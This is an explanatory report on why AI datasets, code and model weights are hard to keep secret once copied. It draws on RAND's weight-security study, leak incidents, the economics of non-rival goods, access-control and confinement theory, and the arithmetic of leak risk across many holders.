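# Why datasets, code and model weights are hard to keep secret once copied

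## What the artefacts are and what keeping them secret requires

Datasets, computer programs and trained AI models are all digital files. A computer can copy them exactly, and the owner still has the original. Economists call such goods non-rival, because one party's use leaves no less for anyone else. Owners still have reason to keep some files secret, such as a hospital's patient records, the code of a software company's product, or an AI developer's models, which may have cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. This report calls such a file or set of files an artefact. Its secrecy depends on who holds copies of it.

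The main artefacts of AI development are the training dataset, the source code and the model weights. They differ in size, in how many people must work with them, and in what an outsider can do with them.

### Datasets, source code and weights

A training dataset is the collection of examples a model learns from, such as text, images, recordings and the labels people have attached to them. For a large language model, which is an AI model that produces text, the dataset runs to terabytes (a terabyte, or TB, is a thousand gigabytes). The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect AI models from theft, cited a rumoured figure of more than 10 TB for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Many people handle this data as they gather, clean and filter it and test mixtures of it. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, argued in The Record's *Microsoft exposed terabytes of data* that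 this constant handling and sharing between teams makes accidental exposures hard to monitor and avoid. Wiz sells cloud security, but it is plausible that accidents are harder to prevent when many people handle the data.

An outsider who obtains a dataset can train a model on it. They can also read it, which matters most when it contains medical files or private messages. Much of the content may never have been secret. RAND pointed out that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. In that case, only the selection, the cleaning and any private material the developer added remain confidential.

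Source code is the human-readable text of a program. An AI developer's code prepares the data, trains the model and runs the finished version. It also sets out the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. Code takes up far less space than data or weights, and RAND judges that an architecture can be compact enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the building. Researchers need the details to improve the model and engineers need them to make it run faster, so restricting access slows the work down. An outsider with the code learns the developer's methods and can search it for security holes, but would still need data and a great deal of computing power to produce a working model.

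Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Together with the architecture, they let anyone with enough hardware run the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, the company also released a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure as separate items. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and the programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave their total size as 1.56 TB, or about four and a half bits per weight. The whole set fits on one portable drive.

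Weights are the most valuable of the three to an outsider because they contain the result of all the earlier spending. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. A company that offers a model through its own website can enforce safeguards by refusing requests and closing accounts, but it can't do this when someone runs the model elsewhere.

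The release of Kimi K3 shows how little else a competent outsider needs. That same day, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Outsiders do still need enough hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as compatible, and that is data-centre equipment.

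RAND gave two reasons why weights, despite their value, may be the easiest of the three to guard. Most people who use a model need only its answers, so a developer can let them query it without giving them access to the file. A transfer of several terabytes is also easier to notice than one of a few pages of code. This second reason is weaker, because size helps only if somebody is watching the traffic, and holders can shrink the file. One Hugging Face user has already published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of Kimi K3. At 2.5 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would occupy about 0.9 TB.

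### Secrecy as a condition on every copy

An artefact stays secret only while everyone who holds a copy has the owner's permission. There is usually more than one copy, and guarding the main one does not protect the others. RAND listed five settings in which a developer may have to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs the model on its own machines. In the last setting, secrecy depends partly on the other organisation's security staff, whom the owner does not employ.

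Other copies are unplanned. Backup systems make duplicates automatically. Training programs save snapshots of the weights at intermediate stages, called checkpoints, which can stay on disk long after training ends. A researcher may make a temporary copy for an experiment and forget to delete it. RAND collected examples of leaks from outside AI. In one, attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure part of its systems. In another, an employee of London's Heathrow Airport dropped a memory stick in the street that held unencrypted details of security patrols and camera locations.

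A case at Microsoft shows how long such a copy can stay exposed. A Microsoft researcher who was contributing to open-source AI models posted a link in a public code repository. The link contained a token, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it into a storage account, and it gave access to far more than the researcher intended. According to Microsoft (2023), the account held backups of two former employees' workstations and their internal messages, but no customer data. ITPro's *Microsoft mishap leaves 38TB of private data exposed for three years* put the volume at up to 38 TB and reported that the backups contained passwords and private keys. The exposure began in 2020. Microsoft's scanning system detected the link at some point, but the company's process wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Wiz, an outside firm, reported the problem in June 2023, and Microsoft closed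 the access two days later. This stopped further downloads but could not affect any copies people had already made.

The theft of a physical object is easier to notice and reverse than the copying of a file. The owner of a stolen painting can see that it is gone, and has everything back if the police find it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner can learn of it only from indirect signs, such as an entry in an access log, unusual network traffic, or the copy turning up somewhere else. Sometimes a physical theft reveals that data has been exposed. In a case RAND described, the stolen laptop of an employee at the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. A missing laptop is hard to overlook, but if someone had copied the same records over a network, nothing would have been missing. Recovering a laptop also does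 not prove that nobody copied its disk in the meantime.

### How owners restrict access, and how files get out

The usual defence is access control, in which a computer system enforces rules on who may read, change or run a file. Most of the definitions in *access control*, a glossary page from the US standards agency NIST, describe it as granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information. Such rules depend on authentication, which NIST defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. When an engineer signs in with a password and a hardware key, she authenticates herself, and the storage system then checks whether her account may open the folder containing the weights. Microsoft's link required no proof of identity because somebody had configured the storage system to let in anyone who had the token.

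Encryption instead scrambles a file's contents so that only someone with the right key can read them. The Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) describes this as changing "plain text into ciphertext". How much this helps depends on the state of the data, which the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, classifies as at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) or in use (being processed). Encryption at rest prevents someone who steals a disk from reading its data without the key, and encryption in transit does the same for someone who intercepts network traffic.

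Data in use are harder to protect because a processor ordinarily has to work on them unencrypted. *Confidential computing*, a page by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that unauthorised people may read or alter data at this stage, for example while a cloud service is processing them. The proposed remedy is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to protect data during computation, even from the machine's operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes protecting stored and transmitted data as common practice and protecting data in use as "the new frontier". The experts RAND interviewed strongly favoured the technique for model weights, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

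Encryption also creates a new secret, the key, which is a very small file. When the decryption key for DVDs got out, the film studios' copy-protection scheme became worthless. Several people usually hold even a well-protected key. Experts told RAND that some staff in technical operations or legal departments have emergency access to all the relevant keys, even in organisations with several layers of defence.

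Those staff are insiders. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. For a file, insiders include employees, contractors and licensed recipients to whom the owner has given legitimate access.

Exfiltration is moving data out of a protected system without permission. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) repeats NIST's wording, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". A leak occurs when an artefact reaches someone not permitted to have it, whatever the cause. A theft is a leak caused by someone who took the artefact without permission. In an example from CISA, an employee mistypes an address and emails a confidential document to a competitor, which is a leak but not a theft. Defences against thieves may do little to prevent such mistakes, and CISA accepts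 that organisations can reduce them but never eliminate them.

### Three separate claims

The idea that digital secrets do not last combines three claims:

- Copying is cheap.
- The first unauthorised copy is hard to prevent.
- Nobody can recall a copy that has spread.

All three may be true of the same file, but none implies another, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

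Copying model weights takes little time or effort. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 would transfer in about three and a half hours. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* (2026), another openly released model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows 442,064 downloads, although such figures can count the same user more than once. Yet a file that is easy to copy can still be very difficult to get out of a secure room. For the highest of its five security levels, RAND proposed keeping weights, except when in production use, on a network with no outside connection, under transfer rules so strict that even approved staff could not carry large amounts of data out of the room.

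Likewise, a guard can fail without the artefact spreading. Suppose the competitor who receives the misdirected email deletes it, or keeps it and tells no one. The document has leaked, but only to one known recipient. The owner can ask that recipient to destroy it, or take them to court. The owner cannot be sure the recipient complied, but this is still much better than having thousands of unknown people hold copies.

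A developer can also lose control of copies without any security failure. Z.ai chose to release GLM-5.3, and if it later removed the download page, the files already downloaded would remain on machines it can't access. Altered versions make it harder to find every copy, since a search for exact duplicates of Kimi K3's files would miss the compressed version. Moonshot's licence requires large businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, as Willison noted, but this doesn't retrieve files that have already been downloaded.

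The evidence on these claims comes from economic and security theory, measurements, incident reports, court records, expert judgement and controlled experiments. All of it is limited by the fact that a successful secret theft leaves few public traces. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. Such leaks may be rare, or most of them may never come to light. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counts of known incidents are best read as minimums. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty across the field, where evidence about risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

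## Economic theory: why copies cost so little

Economists explained why copies are cheap long before anyone trained a large AI model. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more copy once the first exists, and for a digital file it is close to nothing, however much the first copy cost. This explains why owners keep files secret and why they find it hard to sell information without losing control of it, but it doesn't establish whether an owner can prevent unauthorised copying.

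### Rivalry and excludability

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) distinguishes rivalry from excludability, and later work on the economics of data builds on this distinction. A good is rival if one person's use of it rules out another's, and excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Romer treated rivalry as purely technological. Two families cannot drive one car to different towns at the same time, and no law can change that. Excludability depends on law as well as technology. Computer code, Romer's example, is non-rival, but its owner can make it excludable through a legal ban on copying, or through encryption and copy protection.

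All four combinations of the two properties exist. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer, 1990) discusses the car, the parking space, the pasture, the software and the basic science in this table. Chips and model weights fit the same scheme.

| | Owner can exclude others | Owner cannot easily exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A private car; a chip in a data centre | A space in a shopping-centre car park; open pasture |
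| **Non-rival** | Copy-protected software; model weights on a guarded server | Basic science; model weights that anyone can download |

Some goods fall between rival and nonrival. A swimming pool can admit a second swimmer at little cost, but it eventually gets crowded. Romer noted that designs and formulas, by contrast, neither wear out nor become congested.

Weights that leak move from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right. They were already non-rival, and the leak removes only the owner's power to exclude others. Secrecy therefore keeps people from a good that they could all use at once. The owner of a car excludes others largely by possessing it, but someone else can possess the same file, so the owner of a file has to rely on locks, contracts and laws.

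Romer took his examples from newspapers. Two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont had threatened to reveal how it made Lycra unless it paid them $10 million. Another firm was under investigation for making replacement turbine blades from General Electric's drawings and metallurgical formulas, in which General Electric claimed to have invested more than $200 million. Both companies could still use their secrets. The extortionists threatened Du Pont's position as the only firm that knew how to make Lycra. Paying them would have bought only a promise, since they could have kept a copy.

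### Why non-rival goods give increasing returns

Romer compared a design with the ability to add. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and a person who can add cannot be in two places at once. A design costs a great deal to create, but anyone with a photocopier or a disk drive can copy it for very little. Romer treated the cost of copying as zero for simplicity, and pointed out that his argument works just as well if the cost is very small.

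His worked example is a manufacturer of disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year, or 2 trillion bytes of storage (the paper prints "megabytes", evidently a slip). To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design in both places. If it had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, doubling every input would have tripled output to 6 trillion bytes a year.

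In symbols, let X stand for the rival inputs (factories and workers), A for the non-rival input (the design) and F(A, X) for output. Multiplying only the rival inputs by some number λ greater than one multiplies output by the same number:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

If a better design is worth anything, multiplying the design effort as well must give more than that:

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. If competition forced the price of a drive down to its marginal cost, the firm's revenue would cover the cost of making the drives but not the cost of designing them. To recover the design cost, the firm must charge more than marginal cost, and it can do so only while competitors cannot freely use the design. An AI developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training is in a similar position. If every company with suitable chips could offer the same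 model, competition would push the price towards the cost of running it, and the developer would have trouble recovering the cost of training.

### Why firms hoard data

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, extended this reasoning from designs to data. They define information as any good that a string of ones and zeros can represent completely, and divide it into ideas, which are instructions for making something, and data, which are everything else. A collection of labelled photographs is data, while a driving program trained on them is an idea, even though it consists largely of numbers estimated from the data. By these definitions, source code and model weights are ideas and a training set is data, but all are non-rival.

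In a simple version of their model, a firm's output is

Y = D^η × L

where L is its labour, D is the data it uses, and η (eta) measures how much data matters. Doubling labour alone doubles output. Doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+η), which at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.06 is about 2.08. The extra gain is small, but it grows as firms share. Each firm learns from its own customers and also from whatever data other firms let it use, so Tesla could learn from Waymo's cars as well as its own. A new firm's data adds to everybody's pool and takes nothing from anyone. If data were rival like forklifts, the firms would have to divide the pool between them.

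The model makes some strong simplifications. It assumes that every sale produces one unit of data, that all firms' data are equally useful, and that data lose all their value at the end of each period. Jones and Tonetti made the last assumption to keep the mathematics manageable.

Firms in the model nevertheless keep most of their data to themselves, because the more competitors know about a firm, the more likely one of them is to displace it. Jones and Tonetti assume that this risk rises with the square of the share of data sold, up to 20 per cent a year for a firm that sells everything. In their main example, firms sell 13 per cent of their data, whereas a planner who weighed everyone's interests, including privacy, would have them share 56 per cent. The loss to consumers is equivalent to a cut of about 7 per cent in their consumption. In the version published in the American Economic Review,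 Jones and Tonetti (2020) also conclude that firms may hoard data because they fear being displaced.

Jones and Tonetti chose the displacement risk rather than measuring it, so the 13 per cent is not an estimate for any real market. When they set the risk low enough, firms sell more data than the planner would like. Their value for η rests partly on what they call a casual guess that data account for no more than 5 per cent of the economy. Still, the example shows that an owner may have good commercial reasons for secrecy even when sharing would cost the owner nothing to carry out and would benefit everyone else. The planner's figure allows for people's dislike of having their data shared, but not for the harm a criminal might do with the data, so it is a poor guide to how widely anyone should share hospital records or a dangerous model.

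### Whether data lose value as others use them

One objection is that data are less non-rival than the model assumes, because a dataset can be worth less to each holder as more people use it. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) gives the example of two firms in the same consumer industry. If both buy the same data, they pursue the same customers and reduce each other's profits, which they can avoid by buying data on different people. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes the same effect among competitors, and the opposite among collaborators, who may gain when a partner has the data too. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026) proposes valuing data with a "rivalry factor" between 0 and 1, which may be close to 1 for healthcare data.

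Copying a dataset does not stop the first holder from using it. Suppose a hospital trains a program to recognise skin cancer from a million labelled images, and a competing hospital then copies the images. The first hospital's program makes no more mistakes than before, and the hospital could train it again from the same images with the same result. The hospital may lose patients to its competitor, which would reduce what it can earn from the images, but they are still non-rival because non-rivalry concerns only the ability to use them.

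So the objection is right about profits but does not show that data are rival. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* cites privacy regulation as a reason for healthcare data's high rating, but a rule that forbids a second hospital to use the records makes them excludable, not rival. Jones and Tonetti's model already includes the loss of profit as the risk of displacement, which leads firms in the model to hoard data. It remains unclear how quickly a dataset's value falls as copies spread. *A Survey on Data Markets* noted that researchers had not yet examined how this effect relates to the price of data.

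### Arrow's paradox

The owner of a secret has trouble showing buyers what it is worth without giving it away. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". If the seller refuses to show it, the buyer has to guess its value, perhaps from what similar information has been worth in the past.

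Arrow also argued that, without legal protection, a single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. The seller could instead keep the information and use it alone, but others might make better use of it. Arrow expected the law to help only partly, because it is hard to say exactly where one piece of information ends and a similar one begins. Using information to make something also reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

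AI developers can avoid part of Arrow's paradox by selling a model's answers and keeping the weights, since a customer can judge the model from its replies to a few hundred questions. However, a competitor can use the answers to train an imitation. Datasets are harder to sell this way, because a buyer who wants to train on one normally needs the examples themselves, and a sample reveals little about the rest unless the seller chose it fairly. The paradox also affects thieves, who must persuade a buyer that stolen weights are genuine without handing them over first.

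### What the original costs and what a copy costs

The reported $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4 is now dated. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training a later model, xAI's Grok 4, cost $490 million. It based this on an estimated 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, priced at rental rates of roughly $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. A second calculation, from chip depreciation and electricity prices, gave the same figure. Both calculations rely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

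Newer models may have cost more, but estimates of the trend disagree. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, used Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and found that the cost of the most expensive training run had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about doubled each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a growth rate of 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) put a frontier run at about $1.5 billion in 2026, but as part of a scenario, not a measurement. Poleg's rate may be lower because growth has slowed, or because the database, which covers only a subset of models, lacks estimates for some of the most expensive ones.

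The final training run is also only part of a developer's costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, less than a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 and 12 per cent of R&D computing spending. Staff are another large cost. For four models, including GPT-4, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) attributed 29 to 49 per cent of development costs to research staff, including their shares in the company, and only 2 to 6 per cent to energy.

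Copying the result takes far fewer resources. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte (8 trillion bits) in about 2.2 hours, and a connection of ten gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. These times assume an open line at full speed. A thief who had to send weights out through a restricted channel would need far longer.

The exact price of storage and transfer hardly affects the comparison. If storing and sending a copy of Grok 4's weights cost $1,000, that would be 1/490,000 of the estimated training cost. At $1 million, it would still be about 0.2%.

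### What a copy is worth to a thief

The gain from stealing a model is at most what the model is worth to the thief in use or what an equally good model would cost to obtain another way, whichever is lower. Avoiding a training bill of $490 million therefore does not mean gaining $490 million. The thief must also subtract the cost and risk of gaining access, which the theory of non-rival goods does not cover. Openly released models limit the gain further, because nobody needs to steal a model that can do no more than Kimi K3, which anyone can download.

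The need for hardware limits what a thief can gain from stolen weights, especially if the thief wants to serve many users. Weights are non-rival, but a chip working on one person's request can't work on another's, and the supply of chips is limited. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports an estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents using frontier models at once. It also puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. A thief hoping to compete with the developer would have to pay for roughly as much computing as the developer does.

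Someone who wants the model only for private use needs much less hardware. RAND gave an upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens for models of GPT-4's generation. At that rate, a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, would cost $5,000. Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle for a pirate business but a weak one for a small group with a harmful purpose. It hardly limits states or large companies that already have data centres, and these thieves may have the most to gain.

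Know-how matters more for code and data than for weights. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research centre, criticised Jones and Tonetti for assuming that one firm's data are readily useful to another. It cited interviews by Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University, who asked engineers and executives how they would use data exported from Facebook to build a competing product. Nicholas and Weinberg concluded that the data were too incomplete to reproduce Facebook and too specific to it to be useful for much else. When part of the casino company Caesars went bankrupt, valuers put nearly $1 billion on its customer loyalty programme, but the official report warned that another company would have difficulty absorbing it.

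Jones and Tonetti's model still works if firms cannot learn from each other's data, contrary to the Center's further claim. Firms in the model can still learn from their own customers, and Jones and Tonetti work through a case with no sharing at all. But the examples do show that a copied dataset may be worth far less to a thief than to its owner. The same applies to a large codebase whose programmers remember why they built it as they did. Like the ability to add in Romer's example, that knowledge stays with people, and each new person has to learn it. A thief can get it by hiring those people, which is one reason a departing employee can be more useful to a competitor than the files alone.

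General-purpose model weights lose less in this way because they are made to answer almost any question from almost anyone. Outside companies put Kimi K3 into service on the day of its release, though they had Moonshot's documentation, which a thief might not have.

The commercial gain from stealing any model shrinks as the model ages, because the cost of matching it keeps falling. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), reproducing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026. A thief who took such a model in 2023 and was still using it in 2026 would by then be saving less than $10 million, and would have to steal again to stay at the frontier. Latecomers can also skip much of the experimenting by learning from the leaders which methods work. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the spending of the three companies they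 studied and found the evidence inconclusive.

An old copy can still do harm after its price falls. A model that could help someone write malicious software in 2023 can still do so, even if newer models do it better. Private data may hardly age at all. Jones and Tonetti assume that data expire each period, which may suit traffic reports, but a patient's diagnosis can remain sensitive for life.

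## Security theory: why access controls stop at the authorised reader and one leak can be enough

A secret file is useful only if some people or programs can read it. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how far a system can control these permitted readers. It can control quite precisely who opens a file, but has much less control over what they do with the contents. When there are many permitted readers, even a small chance that each will leak a copy can add up to a large chance that at least one does.

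### What an access control decides

Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2006), in the NIST report *Assessment of Access Control Systems*, use "subject" for the person, process or device that requests access and "object" for the file or other resource it requests. A permission allows a particular operation, such as reading, on a particular object. Many systems give each object an access control list of the subjects that may use it and the operations each may perform.

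Suppose an engineer at an AI developer runs a program to test a model. The program requests read access to the weights file. The operating system looks up the program's account in the file's access list and finds that it may read the file but not change it. The system then passes the contents to the program, and the access control has no further role. If the program writes the same numbers to a new file, that file is a separate object with its own access list. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines discretionary control as control that an object's creator may change. Under such control, the engineer can decide who reads the new file.

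Stricter systems also restrict where information may go by giving files and users security levels and stopping users from passing information to someone at a different level. myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces security requirements, contrasts this with a discretionary policy that lets a user pass information to anyone at the same level. It describes the discretionary policy as "bounded by the system", so the owner may need other safeguards once the information leaves. Access lists on the developer's servers don't apply to a photograph of a screen or a copy on a portable drive.

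It can even be hard to establish who might gain a permission. Hu and colleagues call a system safe if no permission can leak to an unauthorised subject, and cite a 1976 proof that safety is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every possible system, whether it is safe. Designers avoid this problem by adding constraints that keep the rules simple enough to check. But this kind of safety covers only permissions, so a safe system can still let an authorised engineer copy everything she is allowed to read.

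### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked whether a system could let a program read confidential data and still prevent it from passing the data on. In his example, a customer runs someone else's program, which he calls the service. A company might, for instance, run its payroll through an outside supplier's tax program. The program must read the salaries to calculate the tax, and it might secretly send them to the supplier. If it calculates the tax wrongly, the company has the wrong answer as evidence, but there will generally be no sign of a leak.

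Lampson's list includes leaks in which the service stores the data until its owner next uses the service, writes the data to a file in the owner's directory, or sends the owner a message. A system can block these by restricting where the service may write. A leak through the bill is harder to block, because the owner has to receive a copy and the service can encode information in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but does not eliminate it.

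A service that is only allowed to read files can still send messages. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The service can therefore signal a one by holding a file open and a zero by closing it, and a cooperating program can read the signal by trying to open the same file. Two more files act as clocks to keep the programs in step. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the computer while the other program measures the machine's speed. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can make it reliable as long as the service has any effect on the speed. He called this a covert channel because nobody intended the computer's workload to carry information.

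Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. This would work, but he judged it "quite impractical" because it would also rule out ordinary requests to the operating system, which can leak data. His more workable rules confine every program the service calls, unless the customer trusts it, and let the customer set the bill and the computer's workload in advance. The operating system might then have to slow the service down or generate meaningless disk activity to match. These rules depend on finding every channel, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to do so in even a moderately complex system. He still thought that a trustworthy system was possible, and for customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much data the covert channels could carry.

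Such a limit protects a large file much better than a small one. At 100 bits per second, sending the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 would take almost 4,000 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key. Lampson's rules also cover only programs, not people, who can carry information out in their heads, as RAND warned about model architectures.

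### Why copy protection has to hand over the key

Companies that sell films face a harder version of the problem, because the authorised reader is a customer who owns the player. Encryption can protect a film on a disc or during a download, but the player has to decrypt it before anyone can watch. The customer's equipment must therefore hold the key or receive the film already decoded. A determined customer can search the equipment for the key or record its output.

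*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, gives satellite television as an example. All subscribers receive the same encrypted broadcast, so the company has to make the same key available in what may be millions of homes. Companies changed their keys every few seconds to make a stolen one less useful, but a fast enough network could pass on each new key. A subscriber could instead record the decoded programme with a video-capture card, which cost about $100.

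Biddle and colleagues also asked how far the damage from one break would reach. In a "break once, break everywhere" system, an attacker can use what they learn from breaking one player to break all the others. The scrambling system on DVDs had this weakness, and the method of undoing it spread around the world despite a law against such tools. A better design makes an attacker start again with each player. This protects the system as a whole, but does little for a film that one broken player has already decoded, since everyone else can copy the result.

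Software sellers can instead make a program check which machine it is on, or look for a small plug-in device, so that it won't run if the check fails. Biddle and colleagues considered this easier than protecting a film, because the program has to resist tampering but does not have to keep a secret. But they observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system released by then. Users can fake the machine's identity or remove the check from the program.

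Weights that a developer installs on another organisation's computers are exposed in the same way as the film. The processor has to work on unencrypted weights, and the organisation that controls it can copy them unless a trusted execution environment prevents this. A developer that runs the model on its own computers and sells only the answers avoids the problem, because its customers never need the key.

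### The Darknet paper's argument and forecast

By "darknet" Biddle and colleagues meant the whole collection of networks and technologies people use to share digital content, from CDs copied among friends to file-sharing programs. They based their argument on three assumptions:

1. Some users will obtain any widely distributed object in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy an object if this is possible and interesting.
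3. Fast connections link the users.

The first assumption means that somebody, perhaps an expert, will get past any copy protection, or a copy will get out before the protection is in place. The other two mean that this copy will reach people who could never have broken the protection themselves. If a system stops 999,999 customers out of a million, the remaining one can supply all the others. Copy protection can therefore only delay the first leak. Biddle and colleagues wrote that existing systems typically protected material for months to years, but admitted that this was weak evidence, because most of the material was of little interest and was also available unprotected.

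How much a leak matters depends on how quickly copies spread. If a network could instantly deliver a file to everyone who wanted it, even sophisticated protection would be useless. Even weak protection would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because a copy leaked in one group would not reach the others. Biddle and colleagues placed the real world between these extremes. Legal action had already closed central music sites and Napster, a file-sharing service that the music industry could sue because it ran a central index. Biddle and colleagues expected that if the law also defeated Napster's successors, friends would share files among themselves and a few enthusiasts would pass them between groups.

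They forecast that "the darknet-genie will not be put back into the bottle". They saw no technical obstacle to file sharing becoming more convenient and efficient, but were less certain about the law. They advised companies to compete with pirates on convenience and price. Extra protection might reduce sales, because a protected song is less useful than a pirated copy. They thought sellers would probably earn more by leaving songs unprotected.

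The forecast about copying has held up well. People still share films and music without permission, despite copy protection. The advice on convenience looks good too. Netflix began streaming in 2007 and Spotify launched in 2008, and both built large businesses although much of what they offered was available elsewhere for free.

Biddle and colleagues were less successful in predicting what customers would accept. Apple removed copy protection from songs in its online shop in 2009, but video streaming services kept theirs and grew anyway. Locked devices, such as games consoles and phones that run only approved software, are stronger evidence against the prediction. Biddle and colleagues had doubted that people would buy equipment with built-in copying restrictions if a competing product had none, unless the law required such restrictions, but many people bought locked devices because they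 liked them for other reasons. Owners have broken the locks on some of these devices, but manufacturers can repair flaws through updates and bar altered machines from online services.

These successes are commercial. A film studio can make money while some people watch pirated copies if enough others pay. A hospital whose patient records are circulating gets no comparable benefit when many people choose not to read them, and neither does a developer that keeps its weights secret to prevent dangerous uses when many people choose not to misuse a leaked copy.

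### Where the argument applies to model weights

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to objects distributed to "thousands or millions of practically anonymous users". They set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which usually have far fewer holders. Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers belong with the industrial secrets. A company that sells a model's answers does not send customers the weights, whereas even a streaming service sends each customer the whole film. The paper's first assumption therefore does not hold for closed weights, and the paper gives no reason to think they must leak.

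If model weights do leak, the rest of the argument applies fairly well. The release of Kimi K3 showed how quickly companies can put a model into service once its weights are available. Most people lack the hardware to run such a model, so they have less reason to copy the file than to copy a film, but they can use the model through a company that has the hardware.

In an intermediate case, a developer shares weights with a large but limited group. Meta did this in 2023 with LLaMA, which leaked soon after the company gave it to approved researchers. The developer knows who the recipients are, and each has agreed to conditions. But the developer has to rely on every one of them, so the risk of a leak grows with their number.

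### The arithmetic of many holders

Let p be the chance that any one holder lets a copy out in a given year, whether by accident or on purpose. The chance that this holder does not is 1 − p. If there are two holders, the chance that neither does is (1 − p)², and for three it is (1 − p)³, as Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, explains in a discussion of conspiracies. For N holders over t years, the chance of at least one leak is

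P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

The table shows the result if p is 0.1 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

If each holder of a file has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a year without leaking it, a group of a thousand holders will still probably leak it within a year. Cutting the number of holders to a tenth has almost exactly the same effect as making each one ten times less likely to leak, and may be easier. The count has to include everyone who can reach a copy, such as backup administrators and staff at other organisations that host the model. It also has to include former employees who kept a copy, so it can grow even if the workforce does not.

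The formula assumes that every holder is equally risky, which is certainly false. Suppose that 99 holders would never leak the file and the hundredth has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year. The average risk per holder is still 0.1 per cent a year, and the total risk hardly changes, at 10 per cent over one year and 41 per cent over five. But the best response changes, because revoking that one person's access would remove the whole risk and revoking anyone else's would not reduce it. An owner who can't tell which person it is can only reduce the number of holders and watch everyone.

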